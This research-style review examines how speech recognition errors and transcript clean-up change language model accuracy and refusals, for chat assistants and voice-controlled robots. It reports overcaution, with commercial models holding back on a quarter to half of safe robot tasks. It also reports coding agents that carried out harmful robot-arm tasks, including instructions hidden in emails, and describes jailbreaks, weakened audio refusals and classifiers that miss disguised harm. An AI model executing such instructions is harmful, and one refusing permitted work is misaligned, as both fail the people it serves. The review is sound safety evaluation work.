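1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509

Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the second solves a different problem. In five more cases Llama answered with a quantity other than the one the final question asked for. It made one reasoning error and no arithmetic errors. In the remaining three cases the rewrite had changed the meaning. The judge failed to detect this, perhaps because it was the same Qwen model that had written the casual versions.

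Twenty cases from one model on one benchmark are a small sample, and some may have nothing to do with phrasing. When the team scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of answers changed between correct and incorrect, even though the models always picked the most likely next word. Small numerical differences between runs can cause this. At that rate, a second run on 200 clean questions would change about 15 results, some of them from right to wrong.

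### Lost words and added words

Hu and colleagues think the damage depends mostly on how much of the original text remains. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each alteration, the team measured what share of the clean question's tokens remained and what share of the altered question's tokens was new. Across 18 alterations, including a control, the change in accuracy correlated strongly with the share of tokens that remained (r = +0.79) and weakly with the share that was new (r = −0.28).

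The compressing rewrite kept only 52.1% of the original tokens and lowered accuracy by 15.3 percentage points, while homophones kept 99.0% and lowered it by 0.3 points. Token loss explains the effects of two other alterations less well. Adding fillers kept 94.7% of the tokens but made the text much longer, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Putting the question first kept 95.7% but changed the order, and accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

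The homophone result is weak evidence that misheard words are harmless. HIVE swapped at most three words per question and never changed the numbers, which matter most in arithmetic, whereas a speech recogniser can get more words wrong, including the numbers. The token count has the same weakness as the word error rate, since a transcript with "log" in place of "lock" would still score well.

Accuracy stayed roughly flat until about 12% of words contained a typing error, then dropped. On GSM8K, the loss reached 30 to 40 points when every word had one. Errors did more damage when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%, presumably because a reader can still recognise "pazer" as "paper" but not a word with three wrong letters. At the same proportion of changed characters, replacing letters lowered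 accuracy by 23.8 points, whereas swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4.

Memorisation of benchmark questions can explain only a small part of the losses. A model that has seen a question in training might recall the answer from the familiar wording and fail when the wording changes. To check this, the team used two newer sets of arithmetic problems, one with the names and numbers replaced and one written from scratch. Speech lowered accuracy nearly as much on the first set as on GSM8K, and about four fifths as much on the second.

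### Reasoning and retraining

The team tested one of the models, Qwen3 8B, both with and without writing out its reasoning before it answered. Reasoning raised its accuracy on 164 clean arithmetic problems from 78.7% to 88.4%. The table shows by how many percentage points each alteration lowered accuracy from these baselines.

| Alteration | Loss without reasoning | Loss with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
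| Random letters replaced | 7.3 | none measurable |
| Neighbouring keys struck | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared speech | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressing rewrite | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Reasoning recovered most of the points lost to typing errors but few of those lost to spoken phrasing. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning helps where the original tokens are still there. That doesn't fit the first row, because replacing a letter usually breaks up a word's original token. A better explanation may be that the model can usually work out a misspelt word from the rest of the sentence, but not which of two things a fact belongs to when the phrasing has made that unclear. The numbers are small, though, since a loss of 4.3 points here is seven questions.

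The team also tried to recover the lost accuracy by retraining Llama 3.1 8B. They collected the model's correct answers to clean questions and trained it to give the same answers to altered versions, using a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter). The strongest adapter raised accuracy on casual speech from 57.2% to 58.3%, but lowered it on clean questions from 60.9% to 58.0%. A weaker adapter left clean accuracy almost unchanged but did not help with casual speech. The experiment tested only light retraining of a single model, and training on misrecognised input has helped at least one moderation classifier, AudioGuard.

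### When a clean-up changes the request

The compressing rewrite lowered accuracy more than anything else in the main comparison, although its output looks the most like a well-written question. Part of the loss came from changes of meaning, since the judge accepted only 73% of the compressed questions as equivalent to the originals. But accuracy was still 14.9% lower on the questions it accepted. In the example about Miguel, the rewrite merges two facts into "2 pads of 30 sheets per week", so the reader has to work out what happens weekly.

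Clean-up can also introduce errors into a correct transcript. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe recordings and then correct its own drafts. Without the audio, it introduced at least one error into 13–32% of previously perfect drafts, depending on the recordings. With the audio, it did so in only 1–3%. These figures include harmless spelling changes, and the two conditions used different instructions. Voxtral, a second model that rarely edits, did not show this pattern.

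Some of Gemini's changes would matter for safety. In one medical dictation, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In another, Whisper had transcribed oxiconazole, an antifungal, as "oxyconosol", and Gemini changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. A harmless question about a skin cream could therefore reach a language model as a question about a commonly abused drug.

Recognisers increasingly do such rewriting themselves, as the Qwen recogniser does when its clean-up flag is on. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), which covers an earlier version, compared that version's polished transcripts with raw transcripts rewritten by a separate language model. The polished transcripts scored only 0.03 points lower for faithfulness on the developers' five-point scale. The recogniser returns either the raw or the polished text, so a developer who wants to compare them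 has to transcribe the audio twice.

However, a clean-up can help if developers train models specifically for it. In *Mind the Pause*, Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026) report that about 30% of the sentences two recognisers transcribed from real conversations still contained a disfluency. For Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, they trained one model to mark the disfluent words and another to rewrite the sentence without them. This recovered most of the accuracy that question answering and translation had lost to disfluencies. It may have worked when HIVE's clean-ups did not because they trained on an existing dataset made mostly by adding disfluencies to fluent sentences, so there was a fluent sentence to recover, whereas HIVE's casual speech had also rearranged how the facts fitted together.

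### Deleting too much or too little

The benchmark DRES tests clean-up more strictly. Teleki, Janjur and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Speech Reveals Structural Robustness Failures in SpeechLLM Backbones*, gave language models hand-made transcripts of telephone conversations and asked them to remove the disfluencies. Human annotators had marked the disfluent words, so there was one correct output for each transcript, and a model could reach it by deletion alone. If T is the number of disfluent words that a model deletes, O the number of fluent words it wrongly deletes and U the number of disfluent words it leaves in, then

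precision = T / (T + O)

recall = T / (T + U)

The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had fairly balanced precision and recall. Reasoning models such as o4-mini deleted too many fluent words, and smaller or base models often left too many disfluencies in. Larger models in a family generally scored higher but made the same kind of mistake. Splitting long transcripts into pieces of about four sentences also helped.

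The F1 score can be misleading in a safety test. The table applies it to the self-correction from the lock-picking example, "how do i pick the lock on my own uh i mean my neighbours door".

| Words deleted | Text that remains | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| my own uh i mean | how do i pick the lock on my neighbours door | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| my own uh i mean; neighbours | how do i pick the lock on my door | 83% | 100% | 91% |
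| uh | how do i pick the lock on my own i mean my neighbours door | 100% | 20% | 33% |

The second output scores high but turns a request to break into someone else's home into one about the speaker's own door. The third still contains the harmful request, although it scores low and reads badly. Teleki and colleagues likewise recommend models that delete too little for spoken commands, because these are less likely to lose important nouns and verbs. A clean-up step before a moderation classifier should probably also delete too little rather than too much.

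Fine-tuning for speech raised the F1 scores of GPT-4o mini and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by more than 22 points. Both then scored lower on three unrelated benchmarks of arithmetic, knowledge and conversational question answering, although one of the six declines was within sampling error. Training for speech also made models worse at other tasks in the HIVE experiments.

### Disfluent speech through a real recogniser

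HIVE generates its "speech" entirely as text, and its reported experiments use no speech recogniser. *VocalBench-DF* partly fills this gap. It adds disfluencies and noise to 2,300 spoken general-knowledge questions, using a synthetic voice, and tests both cascades and audio-language models. It reports each system's accuracy on disfluent speech as a fraction of its accuracy on fluent speech.

A cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o kept 95% of its accuracy on average. With fillers it kept 96%, close to HIVE's result for added fillers. When the speaker asked one question and then replaced it with another, it kept 99%, so GPT-4o usually identified the intended question. With repetition, the most harmful disfluency, it kept 83%.

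These fractions exclude the accuracy lost when fluent speech is transcribed. GPT-4o answered 64.4% of the questions correctly from typed text and 60.7% from Whisper's transcripts of fluent speech. Adding fillers reduced this to about 58%, so more than half of the total loss came from transcribing fluent speech.

The 22 audio-language models kept only 82% of their accuracy on average, but many of them were small, with language models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-4o-audio is a fairer comparison with the cascade. It kept only 89% on average, mainly because its accuracy collapsed in white noise. In the other eight conditions it kept about 97%, slightly more than the cascade's 95–96%.

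To separate the effects of the two components, the developers combined a strong recogniser (Whisper) and a weak one (Wav2Vec) with a strong language model (GPT-4o) and a weak one (GPT-4o mini). The stronger recogniser narrowed the spread in performance across conditions by 52%. The stronger language model raised overall accuracy by more than 4%. The recogniser mattered most in noise. In severe white noise, GPT-4o kept 70% of its accuracy with Whisper but only 9% with Wav2Vec.

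Although Whisper is the better recogniser, GPT-4o answered more questions correctly from Wav2Vec's transcripts when speakers often repeated sounds within words (about 40%, compared with 35% from Whisper's). This may be because Wav2Vec spells out roughly the sounds in the recording, which a language model can often decipher. Whisper tends to write a plausible real word instead, which makes the error harder to notice.

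### What this predicts for refusals

None of these experiments tested refusals, so the following predictions are inferences. First, fillers should have little effect on refusals. They only slightly reduced understanding even when they were unrealistically frequent, and they don't remove the words that make a request harmful.

Losing one of those words should matter much more, even though it would barely change HIVE's token count. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that models had refused and replaced one word with a less alarming synonym. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by 2 points at most. If a recogniser replaces the word that makes a request harmful, refusals will probably fall too, in some cases rightly, because the transcribed request is harmless.

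The effect of long, run-on speech on refusals is harder to predict. In most harmful requests, a few words make the harm plain, so linking a fact to the wrong person or thing should not hide it. But sometimes the harm depends on how the facts fit together. In "so my neighbour she's away and i've got this lock and how do i open it without the key", the answer depends on whose lock it is, and Llama lost this sort of connection in the arithmetic problems. Reasoning before answering may not help much in such cases, although it should help with misspelt words.

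On arithmetic and programming, speech lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points more than typing errors did, but on the two multiple-choice benchmarks the gap was 0.3 points and zero. Refusing is more like choosing between options than composing a solution, so refusals might be more reliable on transcripts than complex answers are. In that case, spoken phrasing could make harmful answers less accurate without making the model much more likely to give them.

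This argument has two weak points. First, although the gap disappeared, casual speech still lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, one of the multiple-choice benchmarks, by 4.1 points (about 7% in relative terms), nearly as much as on arithmetic. Second, models may not refuse by the same process they use to choose an answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that two 8-billion-parameter models settled on an answer letter abruptly, whereas refusal built up gradually and seemed to compete with the choice of a letter.

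## Misheard instructions to robots: the study by Jia and Lemon

In *When Robots Mishear Us* (August 2026), Sihan Jia and Oliver Lemon tested directly whether recognition errors make harmful instructions more dangerous. They simulated such errors in instructions from two safety benchmarks, SafeAgentBench and POEX, and gave the altered instructions to embodied AI models, which plan or control a robot's actions. They found that recognition errors can lead these models to accept and execute harmful instructions.

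A voice-controlled robot can be a cascade that produces movement as well as speech. The humanoid in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) is built this way, and its language model calls tools to perceive its surroundings and move its body. A robot that mishears a request may take an irreversible action, whereas a chat assistant usually gives a useless answer.

### Refusing, planning and executing

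SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks, mostly set in homes. It mainly tests whether a robot avoids actions that happen to be dangerous, and less whether it obeys openly harmful orders. POEX covers openly harmful orders. It grew out of research on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Its developers found that jailbreaks made for chatbots do not transfer directly to robots, because harmful text alone does not make a robot move. The model also has to produce a policy, a sequence of actions that the robot can carry out. Many of the policies broke coding rules or made no sense, and on average only 40% could be executed.

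The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes three stages that a harmful instruction must get through to cause physical harm. The model must accept the instruction, the planner must turn it into a plan that serves the harmful goal, and the robot must carry out the plan. Counting every failure to refuse as physical harm therefore overstates the danger, according to the survey.

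Garbled instructions could make a model refuse less often and still reduce physical harm, because fewer of its plans would work. Suppose a model accepts 20 of 100 harmful instructions when they are clean, and 40% of the resulting plans work, so the robot carries out 8. With recognition errors, the model accepts 30, but only 20% of the plans work, so the robot carries out 6. Jia and Lemon report that models refused less often and also executed harmful instructions.

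### What the misheard instruction still asks for

Jia and Lemon describe some errors that preserve the semantic structure of an instruction but make its harm more ambiguous, and others that weaken refusal. The severity of either effect depends on whether the altered text still expresses the original harm.

In an invented example, a recogniser transcribes "drop the phone in the bowl of water" as "drop the foam in the bowl of water". The sentence still has an action, an object and a destination, so a planner can work with it, but a model given only the transcript has nothing harmful to refuse.

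A robot with a camera, however, may see a phone on the table and no foam, and conclude that "foam" must mean the phone. The instruction then carries its original harm again, but the model may already have accepted it. The sensible response is to ask what the speaker wants dropped. A tester would call this instruction harmless if they scored only the transcript, but a failed refusal if they scored only the outcome.

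If the recogniser writes "drop the phone in the bowl a water", the meaning is intact. If a model refuses the clean sentence but accepts this version, the error has weakened its refusal. We would still need to know how often errors do this, and how many of the accepted instructions were still harmful as transcribed.

A separate moderation classifier is also likely to miss ambiguous harm. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) cites earlier research in which text classifiers missed most jailbreak prompts aimed at robots, partly because they relied on surface keywords. Monitors for language models likewise caught mostly explicitly harmful requests. A transcript with "foam" in place of "phone" contains no keyword for a classifier to detect.

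Recognition errors can also turn a harmless instruction into a damaging one. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" and sends a parcel to the wrong address. Refusal training would not prevent this mistake, and a benchmark of harmful instructions would not detect it, because sending a parcel to number fifty is an acceptable request.

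Jia and Lemon simulated recognition errors and did not use a physical robot. Real errors depend on the recogniser, the room and the speaker. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) tested four recognisers on eight datasets that included noisy, accented, impaired and spontaneous speech, and found that performance and the tendency to invent words varied considerably. A simulated mix of errors may therefore be a poor match for the errors a particular robot makes.

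### How current models handle clean robot tasks

The effect of recognition errors also depends on how often models refuse when they receive the instruction correctly. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested this with written instructions and computer-generated images of robots at work. The model is given one image in each of 1,092 snapshot tasks, and two to eight images in order, showing how a job is going, in each of 540 trajectory tasks.

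On snapshots, the model must choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or go ahead with precautions. On trajectories, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call for human help. A decision counts as complete only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the risk and picks a next action that would work.

The table gives percentages for snapshots first, then trajectories. "Harmful, went ahead" is the share of tasks calling for refusal in which the model proceeded. "Safe, held back" is the share of safe tasks in which it did not proceed.

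| Model | Harmful, went ahead | Safe, held back | Complete decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 49.2 / 42.1 | 56.1 / 61.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.4 / 1.3 | 41.7 / 26.3 | 55.8 / 57.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 / 2.5 | 47.0 / 31.6 | 51.5 / 52.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 18.0 / 13.9 | 1.9 / 47.4 | 37.3 / 13.1 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 9.7 / 60.8 | 35.6 / 24.6 | 33.5 / 16.9 |
| RoboBrain2.0 7B | 24.8 / 83.5 | 26.1 / 1.8 | 19.6 / 9.6 |

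The three commercial models almost never went straight ahead with a harmful task, but they held back on between a quarter and a half of the safe ones. That figure includes needless questions and precautions as well as refusals. The trajectory figures are also rough because they correspond to only 57 safe tasks. Claude held back on 24 of these and GPT-6 Astra on 15, a difference that could be due to chance.

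The near-zero figures for harmful tasks make the models look slightly safer than they were. On trajectories that called for refusal, Claude refused about 80% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 68%. Nearly all the other responses stopped short of simply going ahead, so they don't count as harmful in the table, even though a robot that takes precautions during a harmful task still carries it out.

A robot's camera might make up for some recognition errors. In tests by Cui and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3% of snapshot decisions completely right with only the instruction, 13.2% with only the image, and 50.3% with both. On trajectories, it got 22.2% completely right with only the instruction and 30.7% with only the images. So a misheard word probably does the most damage at the start of a job, when there is little to see. Most of the snapshot images also come with several instructions, and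 the right response to the same scene can depend on the instruction.

After safety fine-tuning on 40,000 examples, Qwen3.5 4B no longer went ahead with any harmful task. On trajectories, however, it wrongly held back on 71.9% of the safe tasks, up from 47.4%.

Current models did much worse in other tests. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), coding agents controlled robot arms. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation, even when told to write a prohibited slogan. The agents reached an unsafe state in 72% to 94% of episodes, depending on the model and its settings. GPT-6 Astra did so more often with high reasoning effort (94%) than with low (72%).

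Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. One likely reason is that EmbodiSafety lists refusal among the possible responses, while a coding agent is given a task and the means to do it. The tasks also differ, and some of the attacks on the coding agents were instructions hidden in emails and software updates. If a robot never refuses clean instructions, recognition errors can't make it refuse less often and can only change what it does.

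Robots can also cause damage through bad planning. In *LEASH* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each dropped a phone into a bowl of water. With the LEASH safeguard, which adds a reviewer, both models inspected the bowl and left the phone where it was. In 276 simulated runs, the safeguard cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of harmful outcomes from 11.2% to zero.

### Correcting the transcript or asking the speaker

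One possible safeguard is to correct the transcript automatically before the model responds to it. This should work best when the error makes the sentence visibly wrong. A corrector can easily repair "drop the phone in the bowl a water", and the model may then recognise the harm. Correction is likely to help least when the error hides the harm but leaves a fluent sentence, such as "drop the foam in the bowl of water", which a corrector that sees only text is unlikely to change. Correction can also introduce harm, as when the corrector in the dictation tests changed an antifungal into an opioid.

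Visual information about the room can help a system correct speech recognition errors. *Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* (2024) describes a system that combines a vision-language model with inferences about the speaker's goal to help a robot interpret noisy speech. The system is meant to follow instructions, and refusal is a separate problem. A robot that did this well would work out that "foam" meant the phone. It would then need to check the interpreted request for harm, because a check on the raw transcript would happen before the error was corrected.

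The robot can also display what it heard and leave the correction to the speaker, an option Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) consider in *Should robots display what they hear?* Someone who sees "fifty" on a screen can correct it before the parcel leaves, without a model having to infer what they meant.

Asking takes time, so a robot should not query every command. Latif, Sandu and colleagues derive a rule for when it is worth the trouble. Let p be the probability that an action is what an authorised user intended. This requires that the person was talking to the robot, had the right to give the order and was heard correctly. A correct action brings a gain G, a wrong one costs C, and a question costs the user a small effort κ. If a question always clears up the doubt, asking is worth G − κ, and acting is worth pG − (1 − p)C. The robot should act when

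p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

With G = 1 and κ = 0.1, a minor mistake such as playing the wrong song (C = 0.1) gives a threshold of about 91%. For a serious mistake such as ruining a phone (C = 9), the threshold is 99%. A transcript with a 95% chance of being correct would therefore be good enough for the song but not for the phone, even if the transcript were the only source of uncertainty. In practice, people sometimes mishear the question or answer vaguely, which makes asking less valuable than the formula assumes.

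The team used recorded audio to test a decision layer based on such evidence. It cut the share of side talk (speech meant for somebody else) that the agent acted on from 41% to 7–10%, and still served 83–85% of valid requests when clarification succeeded. The result shows that an agent can learn not to act on speech meant for somebody else, but not that it can spot a misheard word.

*VoiceGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. The system treats the language model's output as a proposal and checks it before the arm moves. The stop command runs on the device, and in the prototype it halted the arm every time. The tests involved lab members and a fixed tray, and a study with wheelchair users is still under ethics review.

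These checks protect people from a robot that misunderstands them. They do much less against someone who means harm, because p measures whether the robot has understood what an authorised user wants. If an authorised user clearly orders the robot to drop somebody else's phone in the water, p is close to 1, so under the rule the robot acts. A refusal has to come from the model or from a separate check for harm.

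## Harmful requests spoken to complete voice assistants

Several benchmarks play harmful requests to a complete voice assistant and count how many it refuses. This is closer to real use than editing text, but the refusal rate alone does not show how the transcript affected the result. If a cascade refuses 60% of spoken requests, its language model might have refused 80% of the same requests in writing, or only 50%. The rate also depends on the developer's instructions, the tools the model can use and any filters around it.

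Isolating the transcript takes a paired comparison, in which the same language model receives each request as written and then as the recogniser's output. Let b be the number of requests that the model refuses in writing but answers from the transcript, and c the number for which the reverse happens. Among n requests, the transcript lowers the refusal rate by (b − c) / n. By McNemar's test, a standard test for paired decisions, this change is unlikely to be chance if

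(b − c) / √(b + c) > 2 (approximately)

### Three language models behind one recogniser

In *VOICEAGENTBENCH*, Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested three language models, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 8B, on transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper v3. Most of the benchmark's 6,134 synthetic spoken queries test whether an assistant can use tools, for example to book a cab. The safety set has 736 requests, 256 in English and 480 in six Indian languages. They come from AgentHarm, a text benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The researchers also used Gemma to adapt some of the tasks to Indian settings. The requests are long, and the English ones average 28 seconds.

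Every system also received an explicit instruction to refuse harmful requests, and GPT-4o mini judged whether it refused. The table gives the refusal rates in percent and includes three audio-language models for comparison.

| System | English | Six Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Gemma 3 27B | 59.6 | 38.2 |
| Whisper + Qwen3 8B | 56.0 | 46.5 |
| Whisper + Llama 3 70B | 39.0 | 47.1 |
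| Kimi-Audio 7B | 51.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 7B | 7.5 | 15.3 |

Even with the instruction, the best cascade refused only about six in ten English requests. Gemma's refusal rate on these requests was 21 percentage points higher than Llama's. That gap must come mostly from the language models, because the three cascades share a recogniser and the models presumably received much the same transcripts.

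Jain and colleagues then removed the instruction for a sample of English and Hindi requests. Refusal rates fell roughly fourfold for the Gemma and Llama cascades, and by less for the Qwen3 cascade and Kimi-Audio. A fourfold fall on the full English set would take Gemma from 60% to about 15% and Llama from 39% to about 10%. An effect that large could easily hide the effect of a transcript, so comparing two assistants with different instructions would reveal little about their recognisers.

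### What recognition errors cost in Indian languages

Whisper is much less accurate in most of the Indian languages than in English. For every language in the set except English and Hindi, the team did run the comparison described above, giving the same language models the true text and then Whisper's transcripts, but only for tool use. They did not report refusals on the true text, so the experiment does not show whether recognition errors made any model refuse less.

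The next table covers the task in which the model had to choose a tool from a list and then fill in details such as a name or a place. It gives the percentages of correct choices and correct details, averaged over the five languages.

| Language model | Tool, true text | Tool, Whisper | Details, true text | Details, Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 94.0 | 81.7 | 65.0 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.6 | 67.8 | 71.1 | 37.6 |
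| Llama 3 70B | 95.7 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

Recognition errors cost 24 to 34 points in the details. In the two other tasks that the team compared, they cost 26 to 38 points. A better recogniser helped a good deal. With IndicConformer, a recogniser for Indian languages, Gemma got 66.7% of the details right, close to its result on the true text. (For Qwen3 and Llama, the published figures with IndicConformer are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error.)

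Qwen3 and Llama lost only about half as much accuracy in choosing the tool as in getting the details right. Gemma differed because of its results in Telugu, where it chose the right tool 12% of the time. The other two models managed 86% and 91% in Telugu with the same recogniser, so a technical fault is possible. Without Telugu, Gemma's average with Whisper would be about 82%, in line with the others.

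This pattern gives some reason to expect a smaller effect on refusals. A wrong restaurant name ruins a booking, but a wrong name in a request to defraud someone usually leaves the fraud obvious. The length of the requests should also help, because a longer request can repeat its key words. If a recogniser got each word wrong 10% of the time, independently, it would miss all three mentions of a drug's name only 0.1% of the time. Real errors are less independent, since a recogniser whose vocabulary lacks a name will probably get it wrong every time.

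The refusal rates do not show clearly how recognition errors affect refusals. The Llama cascade refused more often in the Indian languages than in English (47% against 39%), even though the transcripts in those languages were much worse, while Gemma and Qwen3 refused less often in the Indian languages. These comparisons also reflect the models' command of each language, the quality of the machine translations and a difference in content, because only the English set includes the original AgentHarm tasks.

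The missing test would take little work, since Jain and colleagues already have the written version of every safety request, but it would need most of the requests. Suppose that switching from writing to transcripts turned 13 refusals into answers and 5 answers into refusals among the 256 English requests. The refusal rate would fall by 3 percentage points, but (13 − 5) / √18 is 1.9, just short of the threshold. The same proportions across all 736 requests would give about 3. The evidence would be somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the translated requests overlap in content.

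### Why audio-language models are a different case

Most safety tests with speech use audio-language models, so their results may not apply to transcripts. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 such models 246 plain harmful queries, first typed and then in a synthetic voice. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success for the query. On average, 17.0% of the queries succeeded as text and 21.5% as speech, though a few models largely determine these averages.

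| Model | Typed (%) | Spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 | 58.9 |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6 | 41.5 |
| Spirit LM | 56.1 | 27.2 |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8 | 20.7 |
| Mean of the other eight | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Mean of all twelve | 17.0 | 21.5 |

Without LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, the average success rate would be lower for speech (15.8%) than for text (18.2%). Speech lowered the success rate for Spirit LM and SpeechGPT, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the two models' relatively poor performance with audio, so the drop is unlikely to reflect greater caution. In each of the other eight models, speech raised the success rate by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

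LLaMA-Omni's result is more likely due to how its developers connected the audio encoder to the language model and trained the combination than to poor speech recognition. LLaMA-Omni, DiVA and Qwen2-Audio all use the encoder of Whisper large v3, and LLaMA-Omni and DiVA both contain an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family. Yet spoken queries succeeded 58.9% of the time with LLaMA-Omni, 7.7% with DiVA and 7.3% with Qwen2-Audio. Recognition errors would also tend to reduce the number of harmful answers.

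In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) compared two audio-language models with Qwen-7B-Chat, the text model on which both were built. They asked 350 harmful questions five times each, and added a written request for detailed steps in the spoken condition and in one of the typed conditions. The table gives the percentage of questions that drew at least one harmful reply.

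| Model | Typed question | Typed, asking for steps | Spoken, asking for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat (text only) | 8.1 | 21.8 | – |
| Qwen-Audio | 19.7 | 44.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0 | 28.5 | 56.7 |

When answering spoken questions, the two audio models were on average 45 points less safe than their text backbone was when answering typed ones. About 14 of those points were already there when all three models received the same typed text, so mishearing can't explain them. The other 31 points appeared when the question was spoken instead.

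Two effects of audio training could explain these gaps. Training a language model to handle sound changes its weights, which can weaken refusals it learned earlier from text. The model also receives speech as numerical representations that may differ from those of typed words, so a refusal learned on typed words may fail on speech even if the model interprets every word correctly. Neither effect occurs in an ordinary cascade, where the language model keeps its original weights and receives text.

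Both teams looked for the second effect inside the models. In Qwen-Audio, harmful and harmless questions formed fairly distinct groups when typed but mixed together when spoken, and Peng and colleagues found the same in LLaMA-Omni. In Qwen2-Audio, which was safer on speech than Qwen-Audio, the groups stayed further apart. These plots reduce the models' internal representations from thousands of dimensions to two, so they are suggestive at best.

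A simpler experiment also points to audio training. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark RedVox and gave eight models complete harmful requests as text while playing them silence or background noise. Most of the open models gave harmful or borderline replies more often than they did to the same error-free text without audio, with a rise of as much as 20 points for Voxtral. This also makes the JALMBench figures slightly harder to interpret, because Peng and colleagues had to add a second of silence to the typed queries for models that require audio, including LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0.

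### Typed prompts as a stand-in for a cascade

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested audio-language models on matched requests in three forms: text, clean synthetic speech, and speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. The main results don't include a cascade, but the text form is a reasonable stand-in for one, because the team transcribed all the synthetic speech with Whisper large v3 and discarded every clip with a word error rate above 5%. A cascade using that recogniser would have received almost the same words as the text prompt, though perhaps with different punctuation.

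This control shows little difference between typed and spoken harmful requests without jailbreaks, and all the models mostly refused both. With jailbreaks, the typed versions were more dangerous. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are more helpful in text, where they write longer, more detailed replies, and that they more often give a short refusal in audio.

The privacy results were different, at least for Google's models. The table shows the percentage of cases, across English and Chinese, in which models leaked structured private data, such as credentials, when a user asked them to extract or format it.

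| Model | Text | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 89.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 81.2 | 74.9 | 75.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro would probably have leaked data about 24% of the time if it had received these requests as Whisper transcripts, because the transcripts would have nearly matched the written requests. Its 78% leak rate on clean speech is therefore a failure in processing audio directly, and a cascade, which transcribes speech first, might have avoided most of it. The three open models leaked slightly less from speech than from text. Varying the voices and background sounds changed the leak rates of all five models by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with clean speech. But the error filter had already removed the clips that Whisper transcribed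 worst because of accents or noise.

RedVox also has a typed condition, and speech was again the worst of the three formats, with 10–44% of replies harmful or borderline, depending on the model. However, only part of each request is spoken. A participant reads out a statement such as "I want to buy an unregistered firearm", and the question, "Please tell me how", arrives as text. Savoldi and colleagues chose this design because models understand purely spoken instructions less well, which would have produced more irrelevant replies. Those misunderstandings would have been among the most interesting results for a test of transcripts. Even with this design, 9.9% of the replies from GPT-Realtime-2, the safest model overall, were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request.

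The language model in a cascade receives no audio, so even with a perfect transcript it can't take the speaker's age into account unless the recogniser or another component adds it to the text. Another part of VoxSafeBench uses harmless words that are unsafe to answer plainly because of the speaker or the surroundings, as when a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. When the text stated that the speaker was a child, the most cautious of three text models warned or refused 92.5% of the time. When only the voice indicated this, Gemini 3 Pro did so 39.5% of the time and GPT-4o-Audio never did.

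### Speech that is too easy to transcribe

The main weakness of all these tests is that their synthetic speech has no disfluencies and is so clear that a good recogniser returns nearly the written prompt. A cascade's high refusal rate on such speech in English is therefore little evidence that its refusals would hold with disfluencies or misheard words.

VoxSafeBench filtered out prompts if Whisper's transcript had an error rate above 5%. One wrong word exceeds that limit in a prompt of fewer than 20 words, so Whisper transcribed every remaining short prompt with no counted errors. Before generating any audio, Wang and colleagues also rewrote or removed prompts that were ambiguous or hard to transcribe. These steps suit their purpose of testing whether models respond appropriately to clearly audible speech, but remove the cases that matter here, such as a request for instructions in which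 the recogniser has replaced the name of the poison.

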